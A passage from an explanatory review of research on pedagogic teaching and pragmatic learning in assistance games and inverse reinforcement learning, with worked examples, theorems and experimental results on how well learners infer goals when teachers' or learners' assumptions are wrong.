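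In a pilot study that the researchers describe as very preliminary, 12 participants cooked with two robots, one from the assistance game and one that used ordinary IRL. The experimenters introduced the first as a student who expected to be taught and the second as an observer who did not. The student did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08). It did clearly better with five possible recipes and no differently with two, three or four. Each person played each version once with each robot, so the five-recipe result is based on 12 attempts per robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student.

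Many participants said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients that would quickly eliminate the wrong recipes. If these reports are accurate, people taught both robots, and the results differed because only one robot could use the teaching. However, 10 of the 12 participants had a technical background, and a two-move lesson is easy to plan, so the finding may not hold for other people or harder tasks.

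### When good teaching is not enough

Sometimes no choice the teacher makes can convey the goal to a literal learner. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) describe a human and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which they have already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top.

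A human who wants the wide shape must put the next block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can put it in either place, and a literal robot assumes that such a person chooses at random. If b is the probability it gave to the wide shape beforehand, then after seeing a block go to the side it assigns

P(wide | side) = b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, this is below 1/2, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. The human cannot prevent this, because putting a block on top would immediately spoil the wide shape. A more rational human wouldn't help either, because the formula already assumes the human chooses perfectly.

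A pragmatic robot infers the correct shape from any starting belief. It reasons that a human who wanted the tall shape would have put the block on top, because that placement fits only the tall shape, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. A human who wants the wide shape puts the block at the side with either robot. The pragmatic robot can read that placement clearly because the human would have chosen the top if they wanted the tall shape. Choosing the top would not have hindered the human, since the tall shape can be finished equally well from either placement.

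Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning solves the whole game whenever each goal has its own signals and sending a signal never lowers the reward. Their algorithm checks for this and takes no longer than planning for a known goal. But the conditions are restrictive. In the block game, a robot with b below 1/3 that never made mistakes would finish the tall shape whichever way the human began, so a human who wanted that shape would have no reason to start on top. The human prefers to start on top only because they allow for occasional mistakes by the robot. When the robot is very reliable, the preference becomes tiny, and only an extremely precise human would act on it. The tests used simulated humans and only these two shapes.

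### From four recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Before 2025, researchers had tested assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human and the assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. Both can place and break blocks of various types. Each correct change earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

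PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned to do almost nothing in this game because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, another predicts what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. In simulation, a human model working alone needed 245 block actions to finish about 90 per cent of a house. With AssistanceZero's help, it needed 179 and finished slightly more, and AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions.

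Real players also took fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Several remarked that after a player made a correction by breaking one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would break others like them.

A correction like that is informative, but it doesn't show that the human in this game is teaching. It is also the next step in building the house, so a literal teacher would make it too. The training gives little encouragement to do more, because Laidlaw and colleagues first fix a model of the human and then train the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. The human model never adjusts to the assistant in return, as the human did in the paperclip game, where that adjustment produced the teaching.

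Their preferred human model combines imitation of real players with planning for reward. It doesn't represent what the assistant believes, so any teaching it does must come from the play it imitates. The recordings covered 18 building sessions by five people. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant, so some of these people may well have been teaching. The model predicted people's actions less well when they had an assistant than when they built alone. This would be consistent with people behaving differently towards a helper, but a helper also changes the building site, which could make anyone harder to predict.

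Laidlaw and colleagues defend leaving out the assistant's beliefs by citing the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and the goal. But that paper proved that the policy also depends on the robot's current belief. Suppose a human has four possible goals, two buttons and two turns to signal. Two presses are enough to distinguish all four goals, but for some goals the human has to press a different button the second time. If the state doesn't record the first press, a fixed rule that chooses a button from the state and goal can't do this. In Minecraft, the blocks record much of what has happened, so leaving out the assistant's beliefs may do little harm there.

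*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave its simulated human a more realistic model of the learner. Fisac and colleagues had assumed that the human can tell what the robot believes, but this human has to estimate it. The human keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief and gives more weight to those that would have predicted the robot's latest action. In kitchens with up to ten recipes and six ingredients, this human and its robot scored higher than teams using three other methods, including a version of Malik and colleagues' approach that ignores the human's estimate.

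In ChefWorld, the perfectly rational human taught best, but one of Li and colleagues' results complicates that finding. In their study, a nearly perfect human with β = 10 came to agree with the robot about the robot's own belief after about 80 steps, compared with about 140 for a human with β = 5. Yet the robot ended up less sure of the true preference with the β = 10 human. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational humans produce fewer instructive actions. This explanation needs a more direct test, because the two studies used different games and algorithms, and Li and colleagues' figures are averages of ten runs.

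All these methods still need the two players to start with a shared understanding of what actions mean. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how they could develop one by playing repeatedly. It gives efficient algorithms that let the human and the assistant each learn a nearly optimal policy without a central coordinator. The human should rarely change how they signal what they want, and the assistant should adapt quickly to each change.

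## Should the learner assume that it is being taught?

In ChefWorld, robots that expected signals far outperformed robots that interpreted every action literally, but the simulated cooks were in fact sending signals. Outside a simulation, a robot may not know whether a person is teaching or only doing the task. Milli and Dragan asked whether a robot does less harm by mistaking a teacher for someone who is only doing the task or by making the opposite mistake.

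### What one walk on the pavement tells the robot

In the grass-and-pavement example, a robot initially gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/2, then sees a person take the pavement. A literal learner lowers the probability to (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3. A pragmatic learner lowers it to 0 because the numerator in its calculation is 0.

If the robot only has to name the more likely possibility, both learners answer "allowed" after a walk on the grass and "forbidden" after a walk on the pavement. With a literal human, both are right 75 per cent of the time, because one time in four the grass is allowed but the person happens to take the pavement. A pedagogic human always takes the grass when it is allowed, which makes both learners right every time, so by this measure the whole gain comes from the human's behaviour.

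The learners differ in how sure they are. With a literal human, the pragmatic learner is certain of something false in a quarter of cases. It also can't correct the error if the same person later walks on the grass, because both walks together have probability zero under either possibility, which leaves Bayes' rule undefined.

That certainty matters once the robot has to act. Suppose crossing the grass earns 3 points if it is allowed and loses 1 point if it is forbidden. At a probability of 1/3, crossing still gains a third of a point on average, so the literal learner always crosses. The pragmatic learner crosses only if it saw the person on the grass. Averaged over both possibilities, the robot earns:

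| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal human** | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Pedagogic human** | 1 | 1.5 |

### A ranking of the four pairings

Milli and Dragan proved that these pairings always fall in a certain order. Write U for the payoff that human and robot share, H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic human, and R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pragmatic learner. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

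The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic learner is the best possible response to the pedagogic human.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the pedagogic human adapts to the literal learner, and does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal learner is the best possible response to the literal human.

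The payoff can be reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The human doesn't have to be rational, as long as teaching a literal learner never gives a lower payoff than not teaching it. The proof also works at deeper levels of reasoning. For any two consecutive levels, a human at the higher level with a robot that assumes the lower one does at least as well as a human at the lower level with a robot that assumes the higher one.

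Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal learner is the safer choice when the robot may be wrong about the human. Their ranking holds, but it compares a literal learner paired with a pedagogic human to a pragmatic learner paired with a literal human, so part of the difference comes from the better human. Someone choosing a robot needs to compare the two learners with the same human. In the table, mistakenly using the literal learner with a pedagogic human loses 0.5 points, while mistakenly using the pragmatic learner with a literal human loses only 0.25.

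The better choice then depends on the proportion p of people who teach. The pragmatic learner earns 0.75 + 0.75p on average and the literal learner earns 1, so the pragmatic learner does better when more than a third of people teach. If crossing allowed grass were worth 10 points instead of 3, the pragmatic learner would do better only when more than four fifths of people taught, and the theorem does not determine either threshold.

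### The test on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both learners on the coloured-tile demonstrations, where the Do group only crossed the grid and the Show group also had to show a partner which colours were safe. Each learner began by treating the eight reward functions as equally likely and ended by guessing the most probable one. The models of human behaviour used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to fit these same demonstrations best, which should have favoured the pragmatic learner.

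As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with the Do group than the literal learner did with the Show group. But the literal learner also did better than the pragmatic learner when both learned from the Show group. That difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that the pragmatic learner is worse with people who are trying to teach. Still, the pragmatic learner's expected advantage did not appear. It did better than the literal learner in simulations where the human followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was how real people differed from the model.

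Some people in the Show group may not have taught. Milli and Dragan checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model described each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the Do group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the Show group. They then simulated a group in which 70 per cent of people taught. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

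People might also switch between teaching and doing within a single demonstration. In a second simulation, the human followed the pedagogic model at each step with probability α and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 best fitted the Show group as a whole, and with everyone at that value the pragmatic learner still reached 97 per cent accuracy. But the estimates for individuals tended to cluster around two values, and when each simulated person had their own α, accuracy again fell to 90 per cent.

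This variation between people explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic learner that is right 90 per cent of the time would still beat the literal learner. Milli and Dragan infer that people also depart from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal learner performs better under these departures. They consider this a stronger reason to prefer the literal learner than its steadiness in the simulations. But the evidence comes from one small task and one model of teaching, and a better model might change the outcome.

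### Why better prediction can mean worse inference

Giving the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses about the reward function. The more accurate model was a mixture of teaching and doing. It predicted the Show group's moves far better than either model alone, even when one of the two made up only 1 per cent of the mixture.

Milli and Dragan constructed a small example in which a model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring its cause. Suppose people hold either values A or values B and choose one of three paths. People with A go left or take the middle, and people with B go right or take the middle. Of three people with A, two go left and one takes the middle. Of six people with B, four go right and two take the middle.

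Two models agree about people with A but not about people with B:

| | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| People with B take the middle | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| People with B go right | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of all nine choices | (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ | (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ |
| Probability of B after the middle path | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The accurate model makes the observed choices four times as probable. For inferring values, only the three people on the middle path matter, since left and right settle the question under both models. The accurate model can't decide between A and B for these three. The inaccurate model favours B, which is correct for two of them. The probability it gives to the true values of all three is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model. (The paper has one factor of 2/3 too many here. That slip would reverse the comparison, but the corrected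 figure supports the claim.)

The learner with the inaccurate model does better because its two errors cancel. Both learners assume that A and B are equally common, but B is twice as common in the data. If the learner with the accurate model started with the correct probabilities, it too would give B a probability of 2/3 after the middle path. Errors can't have cancelled this way on the coloured tiles, where equal starting probabilities were correct because every participant demonstrated each of the eight reward functions once.

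A more general reason could apply to the tiles. A model predicts well if it gives a high probability to what people do, given their true values. Inference depends on how that probability compares with the model's probability for the same behaviour under other values. A model might learn that teachers like to circle and so predict their paths well. But if it predicted the same amount of circling whichever colours were safe, the learner could not use the circling to infer which colours were safe.

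A designer could instead choose the human model that best recovers people's values. Milli and Dragan point out that this is a much harder optimisation problem, because evaluating each model requires considering every reward function the person might have had.

### People who expect to be taught

Human learners seem to cope better with expecting to be taught. Ho and colleagues told some observers of the coloured-tile demonstrations that the demonstrator was trying to show them the colours, and those observers' judgements became slightly more accurate.

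Half of the observers who expected teaching were watching people from the Do group, the pairing that Milli and Dragan rank lowest. A later analysis by Ho and colleagues found no evidence that expecting teaching helped these observers less than it helped those watching real teachers, but the estimate is imprecise, so a modest difference is still possible. The observers who weren't told to expect teaching heard nothing about the demonstrator's intentions, and some may have assumed they were watching a lesson.

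The expectation raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points out of 100, about as much as watching a real teacher did (3.3 points), but it had a much smaller effect on accuracy. Similarly, in the grass example, assuming that it is being taught makes the learner surer without changing its best guess.

Ho and colleagues also gave the human demonstrations to simulated literal and pragmatic observers, and reported the same general pattern as in people. This is hard to reconcile with Milli and Dragan's result on the same demonstrations. The results may differ because the two studies scored learners differently. Ho and colleagues averaged the probability that the observer assigned to the truth about each colour, while Milli and Dragan counted a guess as correct only if all three colours were right.

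Children draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out, and those conclusions can be wrong. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. When an adult deliberately taught them one function, the children explored less and discovered fewer of the others than children who saw the adult set off the same function by accident. Children who got the full lesson also discovered fewer than those whose teacher broke it off early.

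The pragmatic learner reasons the same way about the pavement. A helpful teacher who knew of another function would have shown it, so a lesson that leaves one out suggests that there isn't one. When the lesson was interrupted, the interruption could also explain the omission, and the children in that group kept looking. The inference saves a child from searching a toy with no more functions, but here it kept children whose lesson wasn't interrupted from finding functions that the toy did have.

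### A learner that asks what else the teacher could have shown

Brown and Niekum built the same kind of inference into IRL with BIO-IRL (Bayesian information-optimal IRL), which they introduced in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary Bayesian learner asks how likely the demonstrated actions would be under each reward function. BIO-IRL also asks whether someone with that reward function would have chosen these demonstrations to teach it:

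P(demonstrations | reward function) ∝ exp(−λ × information gap) × P(first action | reward function) × P(second action | reward function) × …

BIO-IRL finds the information gap for a candidate reward function by first running SCOT to generate the demonstrations a perfect teacher of that function would give. It keeps as many of these as the learner has received. It then measures how closely the teacher's set and the received set each determine the half-spaces that define the right behaviour, and takes the difference. The parameter λ expresses how confident the learner is that its demonstrations are informative. At λ = 0, BIO-IRL is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

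Suppose the learner sees one demonstration on the six-cell grid, starting in the bottom right corner and avoiding the grey cell. An ordinary learner can't tell whether grey is slightly worse than white or so bad that it justifies the long detour from the top right. BIO-IRL would lean towards "slightly worse", because a teacher who wanted to convey the detour would have started in the top right. But if the person just happened to start in the bottom right, that conclusion has no basis.

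Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated table where balls had to go into one of four corner bins. They drew 50 random reward functions, had SCOT pick the demonstrations, and gave them to each learner one at a time. BIO-IRL learned from them more efficiently than ordinary Bayesian IRL. But BIO-IRL also uses SCOT as its standard of good teaching, so its assumption about the teacher was correct by design. The test therefore doesn't show how much a wrong assumption would hurt learning.

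A learner that wrongly assumes it is being taught can be wrong very often. In the number game where the program accepts exactly one number or none, the learner that the shortened teaching sets rely on concludes "none" after a single rejection. But if someone picked the rejected number at random, a hundred concepts are still possible. If all concepts were equally likely at the start, "none" is wrong 99 times in 100.

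### How much of the gain comes from the teacher?

BIO-IRL and the tests by Milli and Dragan mainly concern what the learner assumes. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) varied the teacher and the learner separately. They used simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks. Each of the 35 goals specifies which blocks should be close together and which should be on top of others. The learner watches a demonstration, guesses the goal and finds out whether the guess was right. It then practises reaching the goal it guessed.

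Many demonstrations fit more than one goal. Suppose the goal is to put the blue and green blocks together, and the green block is beside the red one. Moving the blue block to the green one also brings it near the red one, so a pedagogic teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. The researchers trained pedagogic teachers by giving a teacher extra reward whenever it could identify its own goal from its own movements. In situations where two goals were easy to confuse, a literal teacher's demonstrations of the two achieved the same goals 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a pedagogic teacher.

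Some learners received the same extra reward for identifying their own goals from their own attempts. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call these learners pragmatic, but they are labelled self-testing in the table because they do not assume that anyone is teaching them. The table shows how often each learner inferred the right goal from a new demonstration, by the number of demonstrations per goal in training.

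| Teacher and learner | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal teacher, literal learner | 30.9% | 68.9% | 75.3% |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 49.6% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| Literal teacher, self-testing learner | 61.3% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogic teacher, self-testing learner | 69.2% | 82.2% | 84.7% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, using both a pedagogic teacher and a self-testing learner adds 38.3 percentage points. The pedagogic teacher adds 18.7 points with a literal learner but only 7.9 with a self-testing one, an average of 13.3, or about a third of the total gain. With 500 demonstrations, the total gain falls to 13.3 points and the teacher's share rises to about 60 per cent. With 1,000, the total gain is 9.4 points and the teacher's share is about 70 per cent. These shares are rough because each figure in the table averages only five training runs.

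A pedagogic teacher also reduces the number of demonstrations the learner needs. A literal learner did better after 500 demonstrations per goal from a pedagogic teacher than after 1,000 from a literal one. When the teacher was pedagogic and the learner assumed it was being taught, 100 demonstrations worked about as well as 500 with a literal teacher and a literal learner.

The teacher made less difference to whether the learner could reach the goals. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a literal learner reached 50.2 per cent of them with a literal teacher and 62.7 per cent with a pedagogic one. A self-testing learner reached 84.8 and 89.4 per cent respectively. By the same averaging, the teacher accounts for about a fifth of the gain from 50.2 to 89.4 per cent. A clearer demonstration helps the learner work out what the teacher wants, but the learner still has to practise doing it.

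The teacher's effect didn't depend on how these learners inferred goals. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also trained a separate neural network to name the goal of a demonstration. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a pedagogic teacher raised the network's accuracy from 38.4 to 46.2 per cent, and with 1,000, from 68.2 to 82.0 per cent.

The self-testing learner's success with a literal teacher does not contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, because this learner makes no assumption about its teacher. The teachers had no model of the particular learner either, and only checked what they themselves would infer. That worked in a simulation where teacher and learner pursued the same 35 goals with the same kind of body, but a person and a robot have less in common.

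### Can the learner tell whether someone is teaching?

A learner doesn't have to commit itself to either assumption. In the grass example, it could give a probability q to the possibility that the person is teaching. After it sees the person take the pavement,

P(allowed | pavement) = (1 − q) ÷ (3 − q)

This probability is 1/3 at q = 0, as for the literal learner, 0 at q = 1, as for the pragmatic learner, and 1/5 at q = 1/2. Since crossing can gain 3 points or lose 1, the robot should cross after seeing the pavement walk only if q is below 1/3. The choice between the two robots has the same threshold, so a robot with the right q never does worse on average than the better of the two.

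The learner can also revise q as it watches. Someone who switches between the grass and the pavement while the rule stays the same isn't behaving like the pedagogic human in the example. A single walk is much weaker evidence. If q starts at 1/2, a walk on the grass raises it to 2/3 and a walk on the pavement lowers it to 2/5.

In 2020, Ho and colleagues ran an observer of this kind on the coloured-tile demonstrations. It inferred which colours were safe and, at the same time, whether the demonstrator was trying to be informative. It learned more about the colours from the Show group than from the Do group. It also rated the Show group as more intent on informing, by 0.09 on average with a standard error of 0.03. The two groups therefore moved in detectably different ways, but a difference between group averages doesn't mean the observer could reliably classify one person.

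Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) tried a simpler check in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*. Their tutor draws two balls from a box in which purple balls are the most common. Certain pairs of orange and pink balls achieve a goal, and purple balls achieve nothing. If the tutor picks pairs that would be unlikely in a random draw five times in a row, the learner concludes that the tutor is choosing deliberately and that purple balls don't matter.

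This learner did best with a pedagogic tutor. The check separates deliberate choices from random ones, but it is a weak test for teaching because any competent tutor avoids purple balls, even one who is only trying to reach the goal. To detect teaching, the learner would have to notice something that only a teacher does. For instance, the pedagogic tutor avoided drawing orange and then pink, which achieves both possible goals and so leaves the learner unsure which one the tutor meant.

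People use more than the choice of actions to recognise that someone is communicating with them. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* describes the established view that people rely on social cues such as eye contact or hearing their own name, together with experience of the gesture. The paper adds that people expect communication to be efficient. A robot that watches only someone's path across a grid gets none of these social cues.

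Even a good estimate of q may not help the pragmatic learner, because q only sets how much weight the learner gives to each of two models of people, and real people may fit neither. Milli and Dragan considered a robot that estimates how pedagogic each person is and found that this made no difference. They suggest helping people to teach instead. A simpler robot might then work better, if people find it easier to work out what it will learn from them.

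## What happens when the teacher is wrong about the learner?

A teacher who tailors examples to a learner can be wrong about what the learner believes, which features it perceives, how it updates its beliefs and how much it has learned so far. A driving instructor, for example, may assume a new pupil knows who gives way at a junction when she doesn't, or fail to realise that she can't see cyclists in her mirror. He may expect her to learn from one correction when she needs ten, or lose track of what she has already mastered. The last error often follows from the others, since an instructor who misjudges how a pupil learns will also misjudge what she has learned.

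A teacher who chooses examples using a wrong model of the learner could do worse than a literal teacher, who doesn't tailor examples to the learner and so has no model to get wrong.

### What the learner already believes

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, worked out how such errors affect a teacher who plans the whole lesson in advance. Their learner gives every candidate rule a score, which starts as the rule's prior probability. When an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where the learning rate η lies between 0 and 1, so at η = 1 it discards the rule. The learner then picks a rule with probability proportional to its score. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that brings the learner's expected error down to ε.

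Suppose the task is to tell moths from butterflies, and the learner considers only the right rule and a rival that mislabels half of all pictures. With equal priors and η = 0.5, each picture the rival gets wrong halves the rival's score, so the teacher needs nine such pictures to bring the error below 0.1 per cent. If the learner actually started out three times as confident in the rival as in the right rule, the same nine pictures leave an error of 0.29 per cent, and the teacher needs two more to bring it below 0.1 per cent.

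Devidze and colleagues proved that the harm from a wrong prior is always limited in this way. If the teacher's figure for each rule is at least 1 − δ₁ times the learner's real prior and at most 1 + δ₂ times, then

learner's error ≤ ε × (1 + δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁)

In the example, the teacher's estimate is twice the real prior for the right rule and two thirds of the real prior for the rival, so the limit is 3ε, or 0.3 per cent. The teaching set is also never longer than the one a fully informed teacher would need to reach a third of the target error.

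The guarantee no longer holds if the teacher gives zero probability to a rule that the learner takes seriously, because δ₁ is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. People seem prone to this mistake.

Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, told 20 adults that a machine lights up whenever blocks B and E are both on top of it, whatever other blocks are there. Each adult then wrote at least three examples for someone who knew nothing about the machine. On average, they wrote about eight examples and rated their confidence that the learner would learn the rule at 6.05 out of 7. Ten new people studied each teacher's examples and then predicted what the machine would do with each of the 31 possible combinations of its five blocks. Only half of these 200 learners made at most one mistake.

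The teachers' examples worked better for a learner that considered fewer rules. Aboody and colleagues gave them to an ideal learner that considered 30 rules, each involving at most two blocks. For 15 of the 20 teachers, the learner assigned a probability above 95 per cent to the right rule after seeing the teacher's examples. When it considered 120 rules, including mixtures such as "B with either E or C", it did so for only five teachers.

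A teacher could easily miss this. If the teacher shows that B and E work together and that neither works alone, the right rule is the only simple one that fits. But "B with either E or C" also fits those three examples. The teacher has a reason to show B and C failing together only if they suspect that the learner might consider that rule.

When the experimenters asked how the machine worked, 42 people named the wrong combination of blocks, and another 45 gave a different kind of explanation, such as the distance between the blocks or whether they spelled a word. Neither of the ideal learner's lists contained rules like these, so the analysis explains only part of the failure. In a second experiment, learners first saw two other machines that worked by combinations of blocks, which brought their beliefs closer to what the teachers had assumed. These learners did better with the same examples.

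If a teacher assumes that a learner considers fewer ideas than the learner really does, the examples the teacher chooses can even work worse than random ones. In Khan and colleagues' model, the two cards at the boundary between graspable and ungraspable suit a learner that attends only to graspability. But a learner that also considers nine irrelevant features is wrong half the time after seeing those two cards. It is wrong about 45 per cent of the time after seeing one graspable and one ungraspable card drawn at random, because random cards usually lie further apart.

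### What the learner can perceive

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner that observes fewer or different features of the world than its teacher. For example, a human driver may slow down because the people on the pavement look like children, while a self-driving car receives only distances and camera images. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the teacher's features, and that the learner tries to match the teacher's behaviour in the features it can see.

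They defined the teaching risk, written ρ, as the length of the part of the true weights that the learner has no way of detecting, after scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1. When the learner sees some features and misses others entirely, this is the square root of the summed squares of the missing weights. It is 0 if the learner sees everything that matters and 1 if it sees nothing that matters. Their theorem limits the gap in true reward between the teacher's policy and the learner's:

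gap < ε ÷ σ + ρ × D

Here ε is the gap between the learner's behaviour and the teacher's in the features the learner sees, and σ allows for features it sees only faintly. D is the largest possible distance between the feature totals of two policies. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they don't change the second term. To reduce that term, the teacher has to give the learner a new feature, which for a robot might mean a new sensor.

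Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner moves left or right at every step, and all it can tell is whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and pace between the last two cells, for an average of 0.75 a step. To the learner, this looks just like going left and pacing between the first two, which earns −0.75. A teacher who paces between the middle cell and the one to its right earns only 0.25 a step. But if the learner copies that the wrong way round, it earns −0.25. In the worst case, then, demonstrating the best policy is the worse way to teach. (If the learner is equally likely to go either way, both lessons average zero.)

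The learner could watch the best policy a thousand times and still not know whether to go left or right. If the teacher instead teaches it to recognise the right-hand cell, the learner can match the teacher's visits to that cell only by going right, so this one new feature removes the whole loss. The teaching risk, however, falls only from 1 to about 0.77, because the learner still can't recognise three cells that matter. The theorem gives an upper bound on the loss, and Haug and colleagues also found in simulation that learners often did well at fairly high risk.

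Haug and colleagues' algorithm picks whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most, lets the learner practise, and repeats. On grids with 100 features, it consistently did better than teaching features at random. It did nearly as well as a teacher who simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature before choosing, which takes far longer and requires knowing the learner's algorithm. Haug and colleagues compared ways of choosing features, but they didn't compare teaching one new feature with giving a batch of extra demonstrations. The case for features over demonstrations therefore rests on the theorem and on examples like the one with five cells. The teacher also has to know what the learner can perceive, because otherwise they would demonstrate the best policy and not know why the teaching failed.

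Small distortions are much less serious than missing features. Devidze and colleagues studied a teacher who places each picture slightly wrongly on the learner's scales. They proved that the learner's error and the size of the teaching set stay bounded as long as these shifts rarely change how a rule labels a picture. A similar result covers a teacher who knows the correct labels for only a sample of the pictures. Both results require η to be below 1, because a learner that discards rules outright can't recover a correct rule after a mislabelled example. Both also require the data to be fairly even. In one constructed case, two unusual examples are enough to teach the rule, but a teacher without them needs six. The study's 160 pictures of moths and butterflies were distributed evenly enough for the guarantees to hold.

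*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the teacher, rather than the learner, can't see the features. Pairs of people played a game in which the learner steered around a screen collecting coloured shapes, some of which gained a point and some of which lost one. After each round, the teacher either typed a message or played the round again while the learner watched. When both could see colour, shape and fill, language conveyed the rule better than demonstration, especially for complex rules such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

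In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see where the good and bad objects were but not what they looked like. Their messages were much less useful. They resorted to directions, such as which objects in the top left corner to avoid, that were little help on the next screen. Even when the rule was simple, these pairs scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations. Not seeing what the objects looked like hardly affected the demonstrations.

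Demonstration still worked because most teachers weren't tailoring it to anyone. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest score possible on that screen, and this share did not detectably depend on what the teacher could see. By doing the task well, teachers passed on a rule about colours that they couldn't see themselves. But the learners had to work the rule out, and with harder rules they found the game more difficult than their teachers did. These learners also had all the relevant features, unlike the learner in the row of five cells, and a literal demonstration can't make up for features the learner lacks.

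### How the learner updates

Mistakes about the learning rate are much more dangerous than mistakes about the prior. Suppose the teacher of moths and butterflies thinks η is 0.9 when it is 0.5. The teacher stops after three pictures, which leaves the learner with an error of 5.6 per cent, 56 times the target. If the teacher thinks η is 0.1, they show 59 pictures when nine would have been enough.

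Devidze and colleagues proved that there is no general limit on this harm. For any given size of error in the teacher's estimate of the learning rate, there are problems where the learner is still wrong at least half the time after teaching, and others where the teaching set is far longer than necessary. In their experiment with 67 candidate rules, overestimating the rate could leave the learner with a high error, and underestimating it could make the teaching set very long.

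A teacher that is wrong about the learner's learning rate can misjudge which examples are most useful and when to stop. Devidze and colleagues found that stopping at the wrong time caused most of the harm. In the example with two rules, stopping too early is the only problem, because a picture that the rival rule labels incorrectly is the right choice whatever the rate. Three such pictures still teach more than three random ones, about half of which the rival rule would label correctly. Devidze and colleagues suggest testing the learner during the lesson and stopping when its measured error is low enough.

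With other learners, the examples themselves can do harm. For the learner with a single weight, the example that would move the weight from 0 to its target of 1 at a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 3 if the rate is really 0.3, and each repetition doubles the distance from the target again. Random examples between −2 and 2 would bring this learner closer almost every time.

A teacher can misjudge the ridge learner just as easily. The false example (1, 2) was the best way to teach that learner a slope of 1 because it penalizes steep slopes. If the learner actually has no such penalty, it will learn a slope of 2 from that example, while any true example would have taught it a slope of 1.

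*Talk at CogSci 2026* (2026) presents a theory of why science teachers use simplified accounts that aren't quite accurate, such as Bohr's model of the atom. The theory predicts that if a learner can revise its beliefs only so far at a time, a helpful teacher will choose the examples that bring those beliefs closest to the truth, even when the examples don't fit the truth exactly. This choice relies heavily on the teacher's estimate of the learner's limits. A teacher who underestimates the learner will teach a simplification to someone who was ready for the accurate account.

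People do misjudge how others learn. The 2023 article *Does the public know what researchers know?* reports that adults extend their own dislike of difficult learning conditions to children. For example, they tend to see spaced practice as undesirable, although children may benefit from it.

It is harder to tell whether people allow for a learner's limits when they choose examples. In 2025, Ham and colleagues found that people's bead necklaces were simpler than the teaching rule predicts. To teach the patterns 00, 100 and 101, people were more likely to make 0010010100, while the rule gives a higher probability to 1000000101. Adding a penalty for complexity to the rule didn't fully close the gap. A model based only on simplicity, with no account of the learner's beliefs, described people's choices less well than the rule did. People may have had in mind a learner who takes in less from each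 example than an ideal learner would, but that explanation still needs its own test.

### How far the learner has got

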